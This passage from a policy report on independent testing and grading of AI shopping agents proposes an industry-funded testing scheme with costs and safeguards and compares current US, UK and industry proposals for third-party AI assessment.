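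Someone must also decide how much steering to tolerate. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop held with the GliaNet Alliance, where participants debated whether agents should only avoid harm or should also advance the consumer's interests, which is closer to a lawyer's duty to a client. An agent that bought a good television for 3% more from a paying seller might meet the weaker standard but would fail the stronger one.

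### A design for the ten agent makers

The association of ten makers described earlier could combine these safeguards without giving up its engineers' knowledge:

| Stage | Rule | How members could still influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Makers hold four of nine seats, and paying more than necessary for an identical product counts as a failure | Only makers know some of the faults |
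| Funding | Members pay an outside trustee, half in equal fees and half according to sales | Together, they can cut the budget |
| Choosing the tester | A random draw from five laboratories at a fixed price, with no right to reject one | They can lobby over which laboratories qualify |
| Testing | 150 new tasks within two weeks of each release, through ordinary accounts | They may recognise the accounts |
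| Backchecks | Another laboratory retests 20 of the year's 40 grades | Laboratories may come to protect one another |
| Publication | Five days to report errors, then the grade appears on a fixed date; the site also lists withdrawals | They can refuse to take part |
| Complaints | Three outsiders decide | They know the product better than the panel does |

Under the old dues, the largest member paid 30% of the budget and the smallest 2%. Under the mixed formula, they would pay 20% and 6%. Equal fees would reduce the largest member's influence further, but the smallest member would pay five times as much as before.

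The scheme would be fairly cheap, at about $256,000 a year, or an average of $25,600 per member. The original tests would take 6,000 runs a year and the backchecks 3,000. Checking the results would take 1,500 hours at ten minutes per run, and writing 600 new tasks would take another 600 hours at an hour each. At $60 an hour, this work would cost $126,000. If each test included ten real purchases, the 600 purchases would add $30,000 at $50 each after returns. Administration would add another $100,000. The total budget is less than the low end of the estimate by Brundage and colleagues for one basic audit of a leading AI developer, although such an audit covers much more than shopping.

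The members could still abolish the scheme or rewrite its by-laws. Requiring outsiders' consent and a year's notice would make either step slower and more visible, but it wouldn't prevent ten companies from leaving. Members would have a stronger reason to stay if a retailer or government required a current grade. The association should also print its funding arrangement beside each grade and not call the grades independent.

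### Where current proposals disagree

CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys a growing number of US proposals for outside assessment, from state laws to companies' own plans. Its companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), describes proposals for audits of particular uses, licensed bodies that certify models, government approval before release, and outsiders working inside AI companies. It also sets out eight factors that CDT considers necessary for effective assessment, and warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

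The sharpest disagreement is about who controls the assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, says that outside assessments complement developers' own safety work but don't replace it. It describes developers as bringing in assessors when, and in as much depth as, is most likely to be useful, and giving them only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, widen their inquiry when they find something, and run tests where the company can't observe them.

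Both sides' concerns are reasonable. The Forum's members hold model weights and information about dangerous capabilities that could cause serious harm if leaked, and they have few qualified assessors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues accept the need for secrecy but would protect it through secure testing environments and confidentiality agreements. The Forum's argument is much weaker for shopping agents, since a tester needs only an account and some money.

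The proposals also differ on payment:

| Proposal | Who chooses the tester? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Koivula and Tlaie | The fund, which rotates assessors | AI companies, with some philanthropy |
| Brundage and colleagues | Preferably not the company under audit | Undecided; the options include insurers, levies and funds run by regulators |
| Frontier Model Forum | The developer | Undecided |
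| UK government | No change proposed | No change proposed, apart from an £11 million fund for new methods |

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to help start their fund, with an independent non-profit running it. This could raise money soon, but it would also give the industry group an early say in the rules. Some supporters of other approaches have interests of their own. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers are natural clients for auditors. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, which arranges insurance, though neither is AIUC's chief executive. The paper states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

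AI companies aren't united on the question either. Anthropic's policy framework calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom promotes a system in which a state sets the goals and licenses several verification bodies, which write the technical criteria. Fathom says these bodies would be fully independent of industry. But if developers could choose among them, Lerner and Tirole's model suggests they would pick the most lenient one that buyers still trusted. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a clearinghouse that would provide both accreditation and funding. That could reduce shopping for evaluators, though testers might be reluctant to criticise the clearinghouse.

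Governments also disagree about how fast to move. The UK government wants to start by building a profession, with a code of ethics and an agreed set of skills. It thinks it is too early to accredit assurance firms or certify their methods, partly because certification might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. In the United States, Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI models* reports that Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers. California is creating standards and a registry for auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. In a letter to the Senate published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other signers ask for mandatory audits under standards set by the government.

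Moving quickly is risky. Brundage and colleagues warn that a requirement covering too many companies could encourage auditors to churn out poor work. The Gujarat regulator had the same problem with audits that the law required but nobody trusted. Waiting is also risky, since makers are already selling agents and shoppers are already using them.

Most of these proposals focus on dangerous capabilities or on auditors, and the UK roadmap explicitly excludes the certification of AI products. The "Loyal Agent" trustmark that Consumer Reports discussed with the GliaNet Alliance comes closest to a rating for shoppers. Participants considered having Consumer Reports take the lead, founding a professional association, or starting a movement like B Corp, which certifies companies that meet social and environmental standards. If agent makers ran the association, it would have the same membership tie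 as the association of ten. Participants disagreed about whether the mark should have one level or three. A single level is easier for shoppers to understand, but it gives makers no reason to improve an agent that already passes.
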